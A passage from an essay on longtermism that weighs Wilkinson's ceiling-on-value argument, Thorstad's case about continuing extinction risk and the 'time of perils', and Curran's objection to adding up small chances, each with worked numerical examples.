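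A ceiling on value doesn't rule out In-Principle Longtermism. With K at 100, a one-in-1,000 chance of securing a million centuries is worth about 0.1, a hundred times our sure gain. But the ceiling does imply Timidity. A guaranteed million centuries is worth 99.99, so a 99.98% chance of any other future, however good, is worse. Wilkinson finds Timidity absurd. Refusing a one-in-5,000 risk of losing a wonderful future doesn't seem absurd to me in isolation. But closer to the ceiling, the same view requires refusing far smaller risks, which is much harder to accept.

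A ceiling can also conflict with the interests of everyone affected. Suppose the same people will exist whatever we choose, and we measure their well-being relative to an okay life, which scores 0. A great life scores 1 and a fantastic life 1,001. We can either give everyone a great life for certain or take a gamble that has a one-in-1,000 chance of giving everyone a fantastic life and otherwise gives everyone an okay one. The gamble gives each person an expected well-being of 1.001, slightly more than the certain option. Yet if we apply the ceiling of 100 to a million centuries of such people, the certain option is worth about 99.99 and the gamble about 0.1.

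One reply is that people may reasonably be cautious about their own lives, in which case the gamble isn't better for them. Wilkinson allows for some caution and argues that a similar result still follows. Another reply is that no life could be a thousand times as good as a great one. This would block the example, but it limits only each person's well-being, so value could still grow with the number of people.

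Wilkinson concludes that critics would do better to dispute the longtermists' facts than to reject the view whatever the facts are.

### Risk that continues

The philosopher David Thorstad argues on empirical grounds that the expected number of future people may not be very large, even if humankind could last a very long time, because later centuries may be dangerous too. If the risk of extinction is the same fraction r in every later century, surviving this one gives humankind 1/r more centuries on average.

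With a risk of 20% per century, the expected future is only five centuries long. Our cut in risk is then worth 0.000005 units, 1/200 of the gain, even though every century counts in full. With a risk of 1%, it is worth 0.0001, the same as with a ceiling of 100. The risk has to be below about 0.1% per century for the cut to be worth more than the gain. So the more dangerous someone thinks the world will remain, the less reason she has to reduce the danger now, though many people who worry about extinction assume the opposite.

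Continuing risk and a ceiling can therefore lower the value of the cut by the same amount, but only the ceiling keeps it low if we doubt that the risk will continue. Suppose we give a 1% credence to this being a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall almost to zero and a million centuries will follow. In a simple sum, that possibility alone contributes 10,000 expected centuries, so the cut is worth at least 0.01, ten times the gain. With a ceiling of 100, the same possibility contributes at most 1 unit, and the gain is still worth more than the cut.

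Thorstad therefore needs near certainty that the danger will continue, which is hard to justify in a forecast about the next million centuries. Wilkinson finds Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive. But in the Forum symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that the case for longtermism arguably depends considerably on the time of perils. The calculation supports this, because without some credence in a much safer future, the million centuries hardly affect what we should do.

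### Refusing to add up small chances

The philosopher Emma Curran raises an objection that would apply even if humankind were certain to last and every century counted in full. Many people think we should save one person's life rather than cure any number of mild headaches, because no single headache sufferer has a claim nearly as strong as that person's. Curran argues that longtermist projects likewise give each future person only a minute chance of a benefit, so each has a very weak claim on our help, and that we may not add these weak claims together to outweigh a strong one.

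Our case shows how much Curran's view differs from a ceiling on total value. If the gain of 0.001 units means five good weeks for each of ten billion people, nobody alive has a strong claim to it. But the same 0.001 units could mean a century of good life for each of ten million people who would otherwise die at birth. The two gains are equal under a simple sum or a ceiling on the total. On Curran's view, however, the ten million have very strong claims, and a one-in-a-million chance for each future person can't outweigh them, however many future people there are.

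Curran's view has trouble with ordinary safety measures. Suppose a new vaccine lowers everyone's risk of death by one in a million. Each of ten billion people has a very weak claim to it, but it will save about 10,000 lives. If we may not add weak claims together, we should spend the money on saving one identified person instead, which seems wrong. A defender of Curran could answer that the vaccine is almost certain to save many people, whereas the cut in extinction risk will almost certainly save nobody. That difference is relevant, but the objection then depends on whether very small chances of very large benefits should guide us, rather than on whether claims can be added. The argument for a ceiling began with the same question.
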